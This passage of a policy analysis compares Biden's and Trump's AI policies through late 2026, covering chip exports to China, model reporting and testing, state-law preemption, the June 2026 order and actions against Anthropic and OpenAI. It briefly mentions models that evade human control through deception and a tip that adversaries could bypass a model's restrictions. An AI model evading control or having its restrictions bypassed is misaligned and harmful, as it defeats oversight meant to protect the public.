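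On the H200, the main difference is that Biden used the licence requirement to keep such chips out of China, while Trump used it to decide how many could go, to whom and at what price. A comparison of legal instruments alone would miss this difference and find a good deal of continuity, because both policies require a licence. That may be why the Wilson Center wrote in August 2026 that Trump had "yet to make major revisions" to Biden's controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment.

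How officials handled the applications supports the same conclusion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If so, even the case-by-case review was less of a barrier than the written policy suggested.

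The H200 decision also conflicts with Trump's own plan, in which his officials called denying adversaries advanced computing power a matter of national security. Winter-Levy had warned in July 2025 that trade talks might take priority over the plan. The administration wanted a presidential visit to Beijing and access to China's rare earths, and it seemed to be avoiding steps that China would resent. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied for months before the January change.

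### Where sales stand in late 2026

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed data centre products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter, as *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports.

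Kress gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent. China's own restrictions are a likely cause. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology and has held back approval for large imports, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting entry to mainland China, while several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. China has therefore received few H200s compared with what Washington was prepared to allow, in large part because of Beijing's restrictions.

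American policy was also becoming stricter by then. Combs (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule*, reports that the Commerce Department finalised a new AI export rule in mid-November, days after Huang resigned. Huang has since returned to Nvidia, but Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that "the status quo is not coming back" and that the United States has begun to escalate. *Jensen Huang's return steadies Nvidia* (The Star, 2026) reports that congressional investigations and concerns about export controls still weigh on the company's business in China and Southeast Asia.

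Some of those concerns are about smuggling, which the Action Plan was supposed to curb. The day after its release, the Financial Times reported that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips into China in three months. Nanos and colleagues now estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. Winter-Levy wrote in 2025 that the administration had done little about enforcement. Until autumn 2026, the administration put more visible effort into licensing chip sales to China than into stopping illegal ones.

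## Has federal oversight of AI developers ended or returned?

Trump ended Biden's main requirement for AI developers, that they report to the government on their largest models, and has not restored it. Voluntary testing by the Commerce Department continued under both presidents. But in June 2026, Trump's officials began to hold back individual models, a power that Biden's 2023 AI order gave no one. Developers now have fewer written duties than in 2024 but more reason to consult the government before releasing a model.

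### Reports by law, tests by agreement

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over private industry for national defence. In section 4.2 of his order (Federal Register, 2023), he told the commerce secretary to collect information from developers of "dual-use foundation models". Developers had to disclose the training they were doing or planning, the results of their safety tests and what they had done in response. They also had to say who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft.

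Biden's definition, in the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as models that help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enable powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Probably few models, if any, had passed the 10²⁶ threshold by the end of 2024, but the duty also covered companies that intended to build such a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

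Developers had to report to the government but did not need its approval, even if their test results were alarming. A draft rule would have made these reports quarterly, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), but Trump's officials apparently never finished it.

Government testing was voluntary. The AI Safety Institute examined models under agreements with their developers, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. The institute could not demand access to a model or block its release.

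### What the AI Safety Institute became

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left shortly after Trump's inauguration. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the office CAISI, dropping the word "safety", but the testing continued. In July, Trump's officials recommended in the AI Action Plan that CAISI work with developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks.

In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, Goldman (2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says this testing focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Biden's definition included all three dangers, along with the evasion of human control, which the firm does not list.

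This is good evidence that both the institution and its work have continued. But the figure of 40 evaluations comes from CAISI's own press release, and Goldman does not say how many date from Biden's term, so it is unclear from this figure whether testing sped up or slowed down under Trump.

The office has also been unstable. In spring 2026 the administration dismissed its new director, Collin Burns, days after he started. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of his appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term, replaced him. In January 2026 Congress approved up to $10 million to expand CAISI, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad.

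### The campaign against state AI laws

Trump's effort to stop states from regulating AI is stronger evidence of rupture, because Biden made no comparable attempt. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. A president cannot preempt state law by executive order alone. In his December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump therefore told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws his officials found too burdensome.

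Preemption need not mean less oversight, since Congress could replace state rules with one strict national law. But Trump acted against the states when there was no federal law to replace theirs. He asked officials to explore a national "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models, which might have revived something like Biden's reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that his June 2026 order mentioned neither this standard nor preemption. He had not given up on preemption, though. That month, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, had been working to push it on Capitol Hill.

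Commentators have mostly treated Trump's campaign against state AI laws as part of his opposition to regulation. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that federal vetting of models would be "a 180" for an administration that had tried to stop states from passing any AI regulation. On a podcast about the December order, Lawfare's editors also discussed the split it exposed on the right between Silicon Valley Republicans and populists in Trump's own movement, which shows that his party never settled on overriding state laws.

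### From the May draft to the June 2026 order

Trump's officials became more interested in oversight after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, said that future models with such abilities should go through a process and be released once "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before companies can sell it, so Hassett seemed to be describing a mandatory system.

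Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. That draft would not have made review mandatory, though some accounts say it would have. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the draft and the signed order by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the government's early access as voluntary in both. The draft allowed up to 90 days of early access and the signed order up to 30, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

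Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) agrees that neither version was mandatory. It adds that Trump's officials inserted section 3(c), which disclaims any licensing requirement, after May. This second claim is less certain, because BGR does not list the disclaimer among the notable changes and Davis Wright Tremaine calls the length of access "the only substantive difference". The idea that the draft was mandatory may have come from Hassett's comparison with drugs.

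Section 3 of the signed order, as the White House published it, works as follows:

1. Several agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
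4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can fix their software first.

The 30 days therefore end when trusted partners receive the model, and the public may have to wait longer. In section 3(c), Trump says nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That wording does not affect any powers officials have under other laws.

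Trump's scheme covers fewer dangers than Biden's, because only cyber capabilities count. But it asks companies for more, inviting them to submit the model itself, whereas Biden wanted their test results. Developers could tell whether they had crossed Biden's threshold of computing power, but they can't tell whether they meet Trump's, because the test is classified. Davis Wright Tremaine warned that officials could widen or narrow their review without telling the public.

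### Did Trump return to Biden's policy?

Goldman made the best-known case that Trump has brought back federal oversight, in *Fortune*, a month before he signed the order. She wrote that his team was "on the cusp of implementing many of the same policies" it had opposed. This was a fair description of model testing, but Trump has not revived the reporting duty. Goldman also suggested that Biden's officials had worried more about ethics and existential dangers, and Trump's about immediate threats to national security. This overstates the difference, because Biden based the reporting duty on a defence law and named weapons and cyberattacks among his first concerns.

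Davis Wright Tremaine called Trump's June order "a marked change" from his own earlier, "largely hands-off" approach. This is compatible with continuity between the two presidents, because the change could have moved Trump closer to Biden.

Just Security rejects both the reading that Trump reversed himself and the reading that he borrowed from Biden. It argues that section 3(c) rules out an "FDA for AI", but that the classified test provides what such a system would need. Whether a model can exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, so a regulator could set a threshold and enforce it. But the current scheme is voluntary, so it cannot restrain a developer that is reckless or stops cooperating. The author works for Mike Posner, director of a New York University centre on business and human rights, who had proposed FDA-style review. That may explain why the author judges the order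 mainly by how far it is from a mandatory system.

Another writer for Just Security thought Trump gave up little in section 3(c), because he could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute and the order did not invoke one. The writer argued that any attempt to create one anyway would quickly fail in court.

Technology companies were less reassured. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter access period a "minor win" for them but said they still feared that a voluntary system would become mandatory, a fear that became better founded within two weeks.

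### Intervention in individual companies

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both from public access, presumably because it could not tell which users were foreign.

According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), officials apparently acted on a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could bypass the models' restrictions on finding software flaws. The agencies had not yet built the classified test that Trump ordered ten days earlier, and his order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing it.

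Two weeks later, OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, gave it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

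Critics from different political camps drew similar conclusions. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute said in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the government's plan to vet advanced models was "not voluntary at all". He objected that officials could make "politically unfavored" companies pull their products late on a Friday afternoon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", close to the phrase the Center for American Progress later used.

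Axios preferred the term "shadow AI policy", meaning case-by-case interventions with few published standards. This describes events better than "licensing". A company applying for a licence normally knows the criteria and who will decide, but Anthropic and OpenAI had no published criteria to meet. The evidence is also limited to two companies in one month, and only Anthropic received a formal order. However, OpenAI consented two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system was voluntary.

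Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. It had refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Defense Department had labelled it a "supply chain risk". A federal judge concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power. The Brennan Center reports suspicions that the dispute influenced the June decision, though allies of the administration deny that it did. The Center for American Progress shares the suspicion, but concedes that action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

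Not all the critics want the government to withdraw. The center wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with disclosure and court review. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, instead complained to Axios that after officials had abruptly removed America's best models "from all foreign use", the administration's programme for exporting American AI was no longer relevant to its decisions.

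### The framework that nobody has published

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August 2026 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still could not determine which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

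A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There seems to be no public record of any model going through the framework.

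The White House kept the framework secret but publicised a different arrangement. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House unveiled an executive order on "super intelligence" the same day. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the event to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." These terms are much closer to the administration's rhetoric of 2025 than to its conduct in June 2026.

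### One model release at three dates

Suppose an American developer is about to release a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and is better than any other at finding software flaws. The table shows how general federal AI policy applies to the developer.

| | December 2024 | August 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must it report? | Training plans, control and security of the weights, safety test results | Nothing | Nothing under any published rule |
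| Who may test the model first? | AI Safety Institute, if the developer agrees | CAISI, if the developer agrees | CAISI and the security agencies, if the developer agrees |
| Who can stop the release? | Nobody under Biden's order | Nobody under Trump's orders | Nobody under the June 2026 order, but Commerce has used export controls to the same effect |

In December 2024, the developer must report its own test results to the Commerce Department, including how well the model discovers and exploits vulnerabilities. It can then release the model whenever it chooses. In August 2025, it can keep those results private unless it has promised to share them with CAISI.

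By December 2026 the public can again use a Fable model, Claude Fable 5.2, so the action against Anthropic did not permanently keep the product line off the market. But our developer has watched that episode and will probably approach the government early to ask whether its model is a covered frontier model. It then hands the model over for 30 days and agrees on a list of trusted partners. The Brennan Center asks what happens if the 30 days run out while officials are still testing the model or disagree with the developer about a fix. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the developer could apparently go ahead, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.
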